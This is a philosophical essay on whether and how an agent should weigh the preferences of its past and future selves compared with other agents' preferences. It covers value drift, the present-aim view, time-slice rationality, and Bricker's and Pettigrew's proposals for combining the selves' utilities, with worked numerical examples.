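# Respecting the preferences of one's past and future selves, and of other agents

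## The question and the ideas it rests on

What people want changes over their lives. A woman who at twenty wants above all to write novels may at forty care mostly about her children and her garden, and at twenty she may already suspect that her preferences will change. Philosophers ask what she owes, if anything, to her past and future preferences. So do decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose given what one believes and wants. Both often compare this with the more familiar question of how far anyone should respect other people's preferences. In these discussions, a "self" is a person or agent during one stretch of time, with the preferences it has then. This definition leaves open whether the woman at twenty and the woman at forty are in any deep sense two beings.

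In 2022, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a simple version of the problem. He imagined a creature that pursues its goals rationally on any given day, but whose goals change completely at midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday perhaps something else. On Monday it can foresee that its work on art will end at midnight, and Christiano thinks it would stop the change if it could. He sees no special reason for the creature on Tuesday to reverse the change and resume Monday's projects. He considers it a matter of wording whether we call the creature one agent or a sequence of agents, one for each day.

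The question is what Tuesday's creature owes to Monday's and Wednesday's. Suppose Monday's creature has left a half-finished mural and some paint. Tuesday's creature could finish the mural, leave it as it is, or sell the paint to pay for a street party. It could also spend part of its day preparing for Wednesday's creature, whose goals it does not share. Christiano looked at how the creatures might cooperate to find reasons for Tuesday's creature to help the others. He held that any such reasons would apply just as well between creatures that had never shared a body.

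A commenter under the post thought he had left something out. Locking in one's present values seems fine, the commenter wrote, as long as one thinks of oneself as a single agent. Once the selves count as distinct agents, it looks a lot like brainwashing someone into agreeing with you. The commenter allowed that this can pay, in a narrow way, if one ignores the cost of living among others who might try the same thing. The recommendation was to make respect for preferences a general default, because agents who do so will find it easier to cooperate with themselves and with one another. (The comment also warned against a kind of altruism that serves what the helper cares about on other people's behalf.)

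Christiano mostly agreed. He replied that a creature with inconsistent preferences should respect the values of its predecessors and successors much as it respects those of other agents, and that the similarity between the selves makes the argument somewhat stronger. He had reservations about future selves with different preferences, because one's present actions may determine whether those selves ever exist, and he was wary of sufficiently novel changes in values.

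The claim the two of them converged on, the parity thesis for short, is easy to read as stronger than it is. It only compares respect for one's past and future selves with respect for other agents, so an agent who gives no weight to anyone else's preferences can accept it and ignore its past and future selves too. It also requires only the same kind of respect, which is compatible with quite different amounts.

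One of the commenter's two considerations can also apply without the other. If reshaping a later self is wrong in the way brainwashing is wrong, it is wrong even when that self can do nothing in return. The appeal to cooperation requires some benefit in return, which makes the midnight creature an awkward case for it, because by Tuesday the Monday creature no longer exists to be rewarded or punished.

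### What counts as a change of values

Value drift is a change over time in the things an agent wants for their own sake. Many other things can change a person's choices from one year to the next, and most of them give the person's earlier self much less reason to object.

One of these is learning. Decision theorists usually describe a chooser with two functions: a probability function for what she believes and a utility function for how much she wants each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the probability of each state times the utility of what the option yields there:

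EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

As *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* points out, an option's expected utility can therefore change because learning alters the agent's beliefs (p) or because value drift alters the agent's desires (u).

Suppose Ana gives to a charity each month. She gives up 3 units of utility with each gift, and she thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of helping someone, which she values at 10. The expected benefit is 5, so she gives. A year later she has stopped. She may have read an evaluation and lowered her estimate of the chance to 10 per cent, or she may still think it is 50 per cent but now value the help at only 2. Either way, the expected benefit is now 1, and her bank statements look the same. Her earlier self would also have stopped if she had seen the evaluation, but she would have been dismayed to learn that she would come to value the help less.

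The same problem arises whenever utilities can depend on the state of the world. One can always raise the probability of a state, lower the utilities attached to it in proportion, and predict the same choices. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that a person's values, rather than her beliefs, have changed. One has to ask what she would have chosen with the other self's information.

In *All of steven0461's Comments + Replies*, the forum commenter steven0461 proposes a distinction that works for much messier cases than Ana's. A person can be thought of as having a mapping from possible beliefs to the values those beliefs would imply. People often use "value drift" for both changes in the mapping and changes in the beliefs fed into it, but here it means only a change in the mapping. Someone who stops caring about pain has undergone value drift in this sense, while someone who gives up eating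 fish after becoming convinced that fish feel pain has only changed a belief.

People disagree about how much of the change in a person's values is drift and how much is learning. Steven0461 thinks most of what people regard as bad values comes from objective mistakes in reasoning about the world and about moral philosophy, and he expects future reflection to correct them. If so, much of what looks like drift is closer to learning, and an earlier self should often defer to a later one. Wei Dai replied that he was pretty worried the correction would not happen.

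The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes epistemically transformative experiences, which teach you something new, from personally transformative ones, which change your utility function. A personally transformative experience need not teach you anything new (*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, 2014). Becoming a parent is the usual example of a personally transformative experience, though it presumably teaches you something new as well. If a choice will change your utility function, should you use the one you have now or the one you will have afterwards? *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* calls the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility insufficient for such choices, because it does not specify how to take account of the change.

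A change of circumstances is easier to distinguish from drift. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who does not want to swim on Tuesday but goes swimming on Wednesday. She may have been too tired after Monday and felt better by Wednesday, in which case her Tuesday self would not object. A man might instead resolve on Tuesday that if he buys whisky on sale the next day, he will not drink it before the weekend, even if he feels tempted. On Wednesday he buys it and drinks it at once. His resolution already allowed for the temptation, so his two selves do disagree.

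Even that disagreement need not come from value drift, because a fixed way of discounting the future can produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes research on how people and other animals mark down distant rewards, which finds many cases where a preference flips as the nearer reward approaches. A simple formula shows how. Divide the size of each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and compare a reward of 50 with a reward of 100 that comes three days later. Ten days before the smaller one is due, it is worth about 4.5 (50/11) and the larger about 7.1 (100/14), so the person plans to wait. On the day itself the smaller is worth 50 and the larger only 25, and she takes the smaller. The formula was the same throughout. (Exponential discounting, which takes off the same proportion for every day of delay, never produces such a flip.)

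The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who always means to save for retirement but always prefers one more small indulgence when the moment comes. Her selves disagree about this month's money, but she has a lasting concern for a decent retirement, and one can call the spending a mistake in light of it. The midnight creature has no such concern. The encyclopedia sets such agents aside near the start, noting that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that she has no ongoing concerns. Most people are somewhere in between. The novelist turned gardener has kept some of what she cared about at twenty and lost the rest, so a standard that both selves accept can settle some of their disagreements but not others.

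Some preferences are conditional, meaning that they apply only for as long as the person holds them. A man who books a table at a steakhouse for Friday wants the steak only if he still feels like it on Friday. If he has lost the taste for meat by then, cancelling doesn't frustrate his earlier preference. But a young novelist may want her books finished even if she later stops caring about them, and that preference can still apply after she loses interest. Monday's creature, which would stop the midnight change if it could, clearly has an unconditional preference of this kind about art. People are often unsure which of their own preferences are conditional, and a later self who wants to be free of an old commitment has a motive for deciding that it was conditional all along.

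Christiano also described a case in which learning and value change are hard to distinguish. At seven in the morning, he thinks there is an even chance that a bell will ring at eight. He is indifferent between a stubbed toe for the Christiano who hears the bell and a stubbed toe for the one who hears silence. At a minute past eight, having heard the bell, he would much rather the other one had stubbed his toe. This is naturally described as learning: he cared about himself all along and has found out which world he is in. In a variant he gave, someone copies him at seven and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell that will ring. Before the copying, he knows that both copies will exist, and he cares about both. Once a copy has heard the bell, it cares mainly about itself. One can say that his preferences changed, or that they stayed fixed on "the real me" while the meaning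 of that phrase changed. Christiano thinks that it all amounts to the same thing. If he is right, there is no sharp line between learning and value drift for any preference that includes the word "me", as a great many do.

### Giving weight and leaving alone

Talk of respecting a preference conflates giving the preference weight in one's own decision with refraining from overriding or reshaping it.

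Tuesday's creature can avoid interfering with the preferences of Wednesday's creature without giving them any weight. For example, it might leave Wednesday's creature entirely free to want whatever it will want, but use up every available resource. It can also give those preferences weight and still interfere with them. If it cares a good deal whether Wednesday's creature gets what it wants, it might alter Wednesday's creature overnight to want joy, which is already in good supply. Wednesday's creature would then have its preferences satisfied, but Tuesday's creature would have chosen them, which is what the commenter was objecting to with the word "brainwashing".

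A preference can be given more or less weight, and strong enough considerations on the other side can outweigh it. Suppose Tuesday's creature could clear away Monday's mural to make room for a dance floor, for a gain of 10 by its own measure and a loss of 6 by Monday's. If it counts Monday's preferences at half the weight of its own, the sum is 10 minus 3 and it removes the mural. At double weight, the sum is 10 minus 12 and it keeps the mural. A rule against overriding Monday's preference would protect the mural at either weight. The sum also requires a common scale for Monday's loss and Tuesday's gain, and it is far from clear how to compare satisfaction between selves with different utility functions. Non-interference doesn't require such a scale, though it does require an account of what counts as interfering.

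The two senses also apply differently to past and future selves. Nobody can reshape a past self's preferences, but one can still give them weight or override them, for example by clearing away the mural. The present self can ignore or obstruct a future self's preferences, change them in advance, or prevent them from arising.

### Sidgwick's question

The comparison between other times and other people is much older than the midnight creature. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, made it in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. An egoist, who thinks it rational to pursue his own greatest happiness over his whole life, will ask the utilitarian why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Sidgwick saw that one can likewise ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later, and why he should care about his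 own future feelings any more than about other people's.

Prudence and morality both ask us to make sacrifices now, prudence for our own benefit at other times and morality for the benefit of other people. If I can ignore a stranger's pain because I won't feel it, then it seems I can also ignore next year's toothache because I don't feel it now. Readers can draw opposite conclusions from this parallel. One is that a person who already makes sacrifices for his later self has no principled ground for refusing to make them for strangers. The other is that he has no more reason to save for old age than to give the money away.

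Anyone who accepts prudence but resists morality has to show that the boundary between persons matters in a way that the boundary between moments does not. Sidgwick thought the distinction between individuals was real and fundamental, but he saw that this reply is harder to give for those who follow David Hume in taking the self to be only a connected series of experiences. More recently, DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* goes further in Hume's direction by taking up time-slice rationality, the idea that "you" at different times are in principle no more a unified decision-maker than you and other people are.

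Sidgwick's question, however, was about feelings, and the creature whose goals change at midnight raises a question about goals. A toothache next year is bad for the man who will have it, and if he cares about his future, he already considers it bad today, when he could prevent it. But on Tuesday the creature may consider Wednesday's goal worthless, or worse. Someone can be fully prudent about his future pains and still refuse to save money for a cause that he now despises but expects to take up at sixty. Sidgwick's question also concerns the future, whereas Monday's creature is in the past, so nothing done now can affect its feelings.

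These ideas raise three questions. Are a person's past and future selves similar enough to other agents that the same reasons for respect apply to both, or does being the same person matter in itself? Does respecting preferences one does not share make cooperation easier, even with a self who can never reciprocate? And when someone wants to help a stranger, or herself in twenty years, does respect require her to serve the goals the other has, or may she try to give the other better ones?

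## The view that only present preferences count

The simplest answer is that Tuesday's creature owes Monday's and Wednesday's creatures nothing. On this view, which philosophers call the present-aim view, an agent has reason to serve only the preferences it has when it chooses. Its other selves' preferences matter only to the extent that it now cares about them or has to take them into account. The view can still support planning for the future, since someone whose strongest present wish is for a comfortable old age has good reason to save.

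Many people hold something close to this view. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, described a group of theories on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it might help to fulfil one of her present desires. He thought these theories were mistaken but also the most widely accepted, and that economists and other social scientists often define rationality in a similar way.

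The formula for expected utility takes one utility function, and in practice people use their current one. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. His choice depends on how likely he thinks rain is and how much he values staying dry and having nothing to carry. How much he minded getting wet as a boy doesn't affect the choice. Pettigrew doesn't think this settles the matter for people whose values change, since one can still ask which self's utilities belong in the formula. A present-aim theorist will answer that a utility function can only guide someone who has it. If Tuesday's creature cares nothing for art or for Monday's creature, learning that the mural is unfinished gives it no motive to finish it. But this is a claim about motivation, and a critic can say that a reason may fail to motivate someone and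 still be a reason.

### Wishes a person no longer has

The American philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a small boy who wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. When he turns fifty, he doesn't want to go near one. Hardly anyone thinks he should ride one for the boy's sake, or even that the boy's wish gives him a weak reason to, outweighed by his present reluctance.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, gives a musical version. All his life, a man wants rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his tastes change for good and he wants easy listening instead. Heathwood thinks that a theory on which playing rock and roll benefits him amounts to force-feeding people things they no longer want. One might discount the boy's wish because six-year-olds know little about being fifty, but the man held his preference for decades as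 an adult, and it still seems to stop counting as soon as he loses it.

Both cases are evidence about what benefits someone, and that evidence doesn't favour the present over other times. Heathwood makes this clear with a second case. Suppose I want pushpin (a children's game) today, but from tomorrow until I die I will want poetry. Giving me pushpin permanently would satisfy my present desire but would plainly do me less good than giving me poetry permanently. He concludes that a desire theory of welfare should count a desire when the person has it and gets its object at the same time, so next year's desires count on the same terms as today's. A present-aim theorist can reply that what would be good for me over my life is a separate question from what I have reason to do now. That reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it can no longer use Brandt's boy as direct support, since we were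 confident only about what would do him good.

The boy's wish was probably also conditional on his still having it. Few children would want a reluctant middle-aged man to go on the ride. According to the abstract of *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, some desire theorists, including H. E. Baber, think that fulfilling a lost desire contributes to a person's well-being if the desire was unconditional. The speaker aimed to show that desire theorists have to reject this, so people who share most of their assumptions disagree on the point.

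Pettigrew's example of Blandine tests the view better than the roller-coaster does. For years she wanted to play in a band and placed enormous value on expressing emotion through music. Recently she lost the desire completely, and she now plans to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place. On the present-aim view, she should accept the university's offer, and her years of wanting to be a musician don't count against it at all. Most people would probably agree that she should accept, but I suspect fewer would agree that her old wish counts for nothing, which is the claim that separates the present-aim view from its rivals.

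### Hedden on a person's other times

A more general argument starts from rational belief. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who favours three different interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and lunch without learning anything new. Frank seems plainly irrational, but a group of physicists who each favour a different interpretation does not. One might conclude that a person has to agree with herself over time in a way that she doesn't have to agree with her colleagues.

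Hedden thinks there is no real contrast between the physicists and Frank. The physicists can reasonably differ because they have different evidence, and if they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they too would have to agree. Hedden defends two principles, which he calls Synchronicity and Impartiality. According to Synchronicity, your attitudes at other times have no direct bearing on which attitudes you should have now, though your past can still matter indirectly through the memories and evidence it has left you. According to Impartiality, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role in determining what attitudes you ought to have as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

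One of Hedden's arguments uses an imaginary machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. Suppose the one in Los Angeles then gets new evidence. Hedden holds that we can work out what she ought to believe from the evidence she has, without first settling who she is. A rule that tied her beliefs to "her own" earlier beliefs would make the answer depend on which theory of personal identity is correct. His other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective on the world, and one's perspective consists of one's present mental state.

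That paper covers only belief. Hedden later wrote a book on the subject. Lenman, who reviews it in *Reasons without Humans*, calls it both ingenious and somewhat maddening, and quotes its principles in a form that covers all requirements of rationality. The machine case can be adapted to preferences. Suppose the original woman longed to finish a novel and the Los Angeles duplicate woke up without the longing. It would be odd if the duplicate's reasons to keep writing depended on which theory of identity is true.

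Critics of Synchronicity include Abelard Podgorski, who argued in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that some norms of rationality govern processes that take time, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments don't undermine those norms. Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing, and that any norms on processes could still derive from more basic norms on how one should be at each moment. Neither addressed the question of whether Tuesday's creature should finish a mural, and it would take further argument to show that norms on reasoning create an obligation between selves whose goals have nothing in common.

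Even if Hedden is right, time-slice rationality supports only half of the present-aim view. It implies that I owe my other selves nothing special just because they are mine. But Impartiality only gives my other selves the same standing as other people, and if I ought to give weight to what other people want, it would be natural to give weight to what my other selves want too. Hedden's position is therefore close to the claim that Christiano and his commenter agreed on. The present-aim view requires the further claim that other people's preferences also give me no reasons, except through what I care about.

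### How future preferences come in

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguished what I now want for now, what I now want for a later time, and what I will want at that later time for that time. Writers on the subject call these now-for-now, now-for-then and then-for-then preferences.

Pettigrew's example of Erik shows how these preferences can differ. If Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month, he will get a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love such a trip today (now-for-now), but at ninety he will probably dislike it (then-for-then). He might now want his ninety-year-old self to have whatever he then enjoys, or he might be determined that the old man should go on the rides whether he likes it or not. Either would be a now-for-then preference, and on the present-aim view Erik should follow it. Hare thought instead that we should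 always have an overriding preference for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible, so Erik's plans for a thrill-seeking old age would give way to his wish at ninety for a quiet day.

Duncan MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, explains in detail how a foreseen preference can affect the choices of an agent who acts only on present ones. The agent may now want the future preference to be satisfied. Someone who foresees a craving and wants it met when it comes has reason to stock up, and someone who wants his future self's life to go well has reason to look after many future preferences at once. Satisfying a future preference may also be a means to something else the agent wants now. A man who wants to write this evening knows he will have to eat first, so he buys food now, though he isn't hungry.

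A foreseen preference can also be an obstacle. MacIntosh's example is a woman choosing a career who most wants a very demanding one, would settle for a moderately demanding one, and likes temporary jobs least. She foresees that a desire for children will take hold of her and probably wreck the demanding career. Suppose she values the three at 10, 6 and 1, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the demanding career would collapse into temporary work. Its expected utility is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and she should train for the moderate one. (MacIntosh gives only the ranking; the numbers are for illustration.)

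She makes room for her later self's children because she has to work with or around the coming desire, which MacIntosh compares to a force of nature. Although this looks like consideration, her present preferences would give her reason to take a cheap pill that stopped the desire from ever arising. Only the first of MacIntosh's routes, where the agent wants the later preference satisfied for its own sake, involves giving that preference weight.

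Most people care a good deal about whether their future selves get what they want, so the present-aim view permits nearly all ordinary prudence. It differs from ordinary prudence when someone doesn't care. If Erik at thirty is indifferent to what happens to him at ninety, then on this view he makes no mistake by ignoring it.

### Holding one's values still

An agent who acts only on its present preferences will usually want to keep them. Suppose Monday's creature can make 10 units of art a day and has thirty days to live. If its goals change at midnight, it will make only 10 units. If it spends all of Monday looking for a way to prevent the change, and succeeds, it will make 290. Given its present goals, it would be foolish to spend the day painting. MacIntosh argues more generally that when a value affects only what the agent itself does, keeping the value makes its object more likely, so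 an agent who has the value has reason to keep it. He adds that a fully rational agent wouldn't need to take precautions, since it would simply keep the value, but this doesn't help a creature whose goals change at midnight or a person whose values may change in middle age.

The rule has exceptions, most involving other people. MacIntosh imagines a prisoner who cares only about a shorter sentence. Others will help him only if he comes to care about keeping agreements, so his present aim gives him reason to replace it. Another exception arises when someone has a present preference about their own preferences. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, and he could get there by spending time with a friend who has the balance right. On the present-aim view, Giang can have reason to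 see her.

Outside such cases, keeping one's values from changing can take a lot of time, energy and money, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the arrangements people make to control their later choices. It also risks preventing learning, which is hard to tell apart from value drift. Someone who makes sure that she will never come to care about fish may also make sure that she never takes in the evidence that they feel pain.

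On the present-aim view, the man of fifty may ignore his boyhood wish to ride a roller-coaster on his birthday. But on the same view, if the boy's wish was unconditional and he could have arranged at six to want the ride for ever, he had a reason to do so. The man is free to spend his birthday as he likes only because six-year-olds are bad at controlling what they will want later.

### Nagel's objection

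Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the present-aim view is fundamentally mistaken about reasons. He held that reasons for action are timeless, so if there will be a reason for me to do something, I already have a reason to prepare for it. A forty-year-old woman with no interest in music might have good evidence that at sixty-five she will long to play the cello, and know that sixty-five will be too late to begin. On Nagel's view, she has some reason to take lessons now. The present-aim view implies that she has such a reason only if she now cares about that future longing.

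MacIntosh lists three consequences of the desire theory that Nagel found absurd. I may have reason to prepare for something that I foresee having reason not to do. I may have no reason to prepare for something that I know I will want to do. And I may have reason to bring about something that I foresee having reason to undo. Nagel thought that anyone who reasons like this is treating his future self as less real than his present one.

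MacIntosh replies that two reasons can conflict only if they apply at the same time, and that reasons from the agent's old and new values never do. Before the change, the old values are her only basis for choice, and after it the new ones are. He thinks that asking her to act on values she doesn't yet hold would disrespect the reasons of the person she is now. He also denies that this makes her future self unreal. She can be certain that the cellist will exist, just as she can be certain that her neighbours exist, without sharing the cellist's aims.

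This works as a defence, because the desire theorist doesn't contradict herself. As an argument against Nagel, it comes close to assuming what it needs to show, because she and Nagel disagree about whether a reason can apply before the desire exists. MacIntosh also has an independent argument, based on a case from Gregory Kavka. A national leader wants as little harm as possible, and can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by coming to want, sincerely, to retaliate if it happens. The retaliation would be pointless slaughter. MacIntosh argues that if timeless reasons require the leader both to do whatever best prevents harm and to want only good outcomes, they require him to form the desire and also forbid him to form it. A referee suggested to MacIntosh that a true theory of reasons might sometimes give us reason to stop following it, and this seems to me the better view of the case. The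 Stanford Encyclopedia retells a story of Parfit's in which a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational so that threats no longer work on him. It is consistent to think, as I do, that taking the drug is sensible but what he does under its influence isn't.

MacIntosh is also less sure than his main argument suggests. In a footnote he considers an agent whose values changed without any rational warrant, and leaves open whether she should keep acting on her old values because they were the last she rationally held. If so, Tuesday's creature would have to resume Monday's art, which is the opposite of what the present-aim view implies.

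But Nagel's principle, even if true, yields less respect for future preferences than one might expect. It carries reasons backwards in time, so it can only carry back what is a reason in the first place. Parfit held that desires never provide reasons. On his view our reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, though having a desire can bring such facts about, for instance because its fulfilment would give us pleasure or its frustration would distress us. Combine this with Nagel and the woman of forty has some reason to prepare for the cellist's pleasure. Wednesday's creature, whose goal may be worthless by any standard but its own, gets nothing simply for wanting it. To show that Tuesday's creature must serve Wednesday's goals as such, one needs to hold both that preferences create reasons and that the reasons they create apply before the preferences exist. Nagel and Parfit each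 reject the desire theory, but neither of them supplies that combination. (Parfit also argued that whoever lets reasons depend on who one is should let them depend on when one is choosing, which helps the present-aim theorist against the lifelong egoist, though not against Nagel.)

### Selves at cross purposes

Nagel's third absurdity can be expensive. Suppose Vera owns an estate that is part woodland and part pasture. At thirty she loves trees, and at sixty she will love open fields just as much. At each age she can pay to convert one plot to the kind of land she then prefers. At each age she values a conversion to the kind she prefers at 8 and a conversion away from it at −8. Each conversion costs 5, and both selves count the cost of both conversions because the money comes out of her lifetime savings, which she cares about equally at both ages.

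| | Sixty leaves the land alone | Sixty fells a field of trees |
|---|---|---|
| **Thirty leaves the land alone** | Thirty: 0, Sixty: 0 | Thirty: −13, Sixty: +3 |
| **Thirty plants a field with trees** | Thirty: +3, Sixty: −13 | Thirty: −10, Sixty: −10 |

At thirty, Vera does better by planting, whatever she expects her older self to do. She gets 3 instead of 0 if her older self leaves the land alone, and −10 instead of −13 if her older self clears a field. At sixty, she does better by felling, for the same reason. So she plants a field and later clears one, which leaves the estate as it began and her 10 poorer. Both selves would have preferred that neither had touched the land. If a third self came to love trees again at eighty and planted once more, the two tree-loving selves would get their extra field but still finish at −7 each, and the middle self would finish at −23.

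Vera's predictable loss may not mean that she was irrational. Philosophers often treat a loss of this kind as a sign of irrationality, sometimes with good grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man, Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He will pay a dollar for each swap, so after three swaps he has the computer he started with and 97 of his original 100 dollars. Alex's fault is that he has all three preferences at once and they are inconsistent. Vera's preferences are consistent at thirty and again at sixty. She is more like two neighbours who spend money undoing each other's work on a shared boundary. Each neighbour may be reasoning well, and we don't usually conclude that the two of them are a single irrational person.

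Some philosophers would assess Vera's way of deciding over her whole life, and call an act rational if it belongs to the policy that serves her best. This helps when the policies can be ranked by something she cares about throughout. She always cares about her savings, for example, and they would be better served by leaving the land alone than by planting and then felling. But by her standards at thirty, the best policy is to plant and then not fell, and by her standards at sixty it is the reverse. Whether Vera could commit herself in advance, or come to some understanding with her later self, is a question about cooperation, which the present-aim view allows.

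The example does show that a life lived this way can go badly by the standards the person holds at each age. But at thirty, Vera can't choose between the top left and bottom right corners of the table. She can only decide whether to plant. If the thought of the wasted money persuades her not to, and this doesn't change what she does at sixty, she ends up at −13 instead of −10.

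## The view that past, present and future selves all get weight

Vera, who planted trees at thirty and felled them at sixty, would have kept her savings if at each age she had given some weight to what she wanted at the other. Suppose she gives weight w to her current self and 1 − w to the other. Planting a field gains her 3 by her standards at thirty and loses her 13 by her standards at sixty, whatever she does later. The combined value is 3w − 13(1 − w), or 16w − 13, which is negative when w is below 13/16. The calculation is the same for felling a field at sixty. So Vera can favour her current self by as much as four to one and still leave the land alone at both ages.

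Some philosophers think a sensible person decides roughly by weighing the preferences of their past, present and future selves. The simplest version of this view starts from temporal neutrality, the idea that a preference's timing within a life does not in itself affect its weight.

### Prudence over a whole life

In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a prudent person as someone who acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want. He imagines a man who sets himself goals in his youth, reaches them all, and in old age looks back in disgust at what he now considers vain pursuits. Bricker thinks a theory of prudence has to find a compromise between the young man's standards and the old man's. The man would have done better if he had satisfied both selves, perhaps by growing into someone who could accept his earlier goals, and worse if he had satisfied neither.

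Bricker finds the compromise by having each self rate the whole life, then averaging the ratings over all the years of that life. He prefers the average to the total because of an example in which a man with incurable cancer can die at fifty or live one more year in mental and physical decline. The man has always thought such a year worthless, and at every age he rates the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. The total for the longer life is 51 × 100 = 5,100, against 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter. Totalling therefore favours the longer life even though he prefers the shorter one at every age, whereas averaging favours the shorter one.

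Averaging can also give the wrong answer. *Aggregating utility across time*, a post on a philosophy blog, considers a happy life of six stages worth 10 each. If one averages over the stages, it is better to add one miserable stage worth −5 (average about 7.9) than three passable ones worth 3 each (about 7.7). Bricker can avoid this result because his selves rate the whole life, and a man who dreads a miserable ending will give a low rating to any life that ends that way. *Aggregating utility across time* also recommends rating whole lives, but by the preferences the agent has when she first chooses, which returns to the present-aim view.

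Bricker's average includes the past. A writer has longed all his life for posthumous fame, and on his deathbed, with his masterpiece finished, he stops caring about it. If his earlier wish was unconditional, as Bricker thinks it probably was, prudence has to take it into account when he decides whether to post the manuscript. (Bricker allows that one could also define a forward-looking prudence that ignores the past.)

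Different choices can also lead to different future selves. Bricker judges each possible life by the selves who would live it. He rejects letting all the people one might have become vote on each life: "My counterparts, taken all together, form a pretty shabby lot." For example, a would-be philosopher hates the countryside, but his only job offer is in Wyoming. If he goes, he will come to love it and end up more satisfied than he would have been driving a taxi in New York. Bricker thinks it would be prudent to go, whatever the taxi driver he would otherwise have become would have thought of Wyoming.

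The same rule seems to recommend a pill that would leave the man completely satisfied with whatever happened to him. Bricker resists this by suggesting that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences amounts to death, so the contented person afterwards might not be the same man. Bricker suspects that identity comes in degrees and that a full theory of prudence would have to account for them. This would change the theory a good deal, because some future selves would count for less than others, even though their place in time would still be irrelevant.

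Bricker also leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent, so a present-aim theorist can accept his whole account and decline to follow it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew tries to say how a rational person should decide.

### The answers Pettigrew rejects

One way to deal with changing values is to deny that they really change. Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday, and you prefer lemon sorbet at the start of the week but dark chocolate at the end. You should ask for chocolate. Your desire for the pleasure of eating ice cream stays the same all week, and only the flavour that gives you that pleasure changes. Pettigrew accepts this analysis for ice cream and for Erik's trip to the theme park at ninety.

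He doesn't accept it for Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from her local council, where she would be a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and conservation work would suit her well. Police work would frustrate her as she is now. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, so if she joins the police she will probably come to care much more about conformity. She would then find police work slightly more satisfying than she would have found conservation.

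The only thing Aneri clearly wants throughout is to get whatever she wants at the time. If that were her constant aim, she should join the police, and she should accept any other change in her values, however drastic, that left her slightly more satisfied. Pettigrew wonders what it would mean to value something if one were so ready to stop valuing it.

This approach also fails for Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing it, she will badly want to have written one, but once it is finished she will stop caring. She will never want the finished novel and have it at the same time. Heathwood's rule for welfare requires that overlap, so it gives her no reason to begin, but Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write the book.

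Another suggestion is to consult the preferences one would like to have. This works for Giang, who wishes he were less serious. But a woman who is happy without children may also be happy to be that sort of person, and if she had a child she might approve of her new devotion just as wholeheartedly. Her preferences about her preferences would have changed too. When the two levels conflict, it isn't obvious why the higher one should take priority. Someone who likes reality television but wishes he liked Handel could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish. David Strohmaier, who reviewed the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021, thought this idea deserved more than the three pages it gets, especially since it returns in a later chapter.

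The last option is to treat a person's values as her beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Effie, at twenty, thinks an army career is equally likely to be objectively worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident in one of these figures, and will value the career at 8.2 or 1.8. She considers these outcomes equally likely, so her expected future valuation is also 5 and doesn't conflict with her present one. On this view, changes of value are generally changes of opinion, and one can learn from them as one learns from other people's opinions.

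Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively better than others, but he objects that this solution needs far too many facts about what is better. There would have to be a correct answer to whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by exactly how much. People who share steven0461's view that most apparent drift comes from mistakes which reflection can correct may find this easier to believe than Pettigrew does. If they are right, much of the problem disappears.

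### Combining the selves' utilities

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves who have to make a joint decision. In a 2021 summary, he describes the current self as having the power to decide for the group until the next self takes over. He thinks the current self is obliged to take the later selves' values into account because its decisions affect them, though it may perhaps favour its own values a little.

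Pettigrew combines the utilities of all the selves but uses only the present self's probabilities. To see why, suppose one member of a group decides for everyone, and they all want the same things but have different beliefs. If she listens to the others, updates her own beliefs and acts on them, nobody can accuse her of unfairness, because they were all trying to get at the truth and she has done her best. But if they want different things and she acts only on what she wants, the others can accuse her of unfairness.

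One could instead try to combine the selves' rankings of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions at once: the group must prefer one option to another if every member does, no one member's ranking may always decide the result, and the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how the members rank those two.

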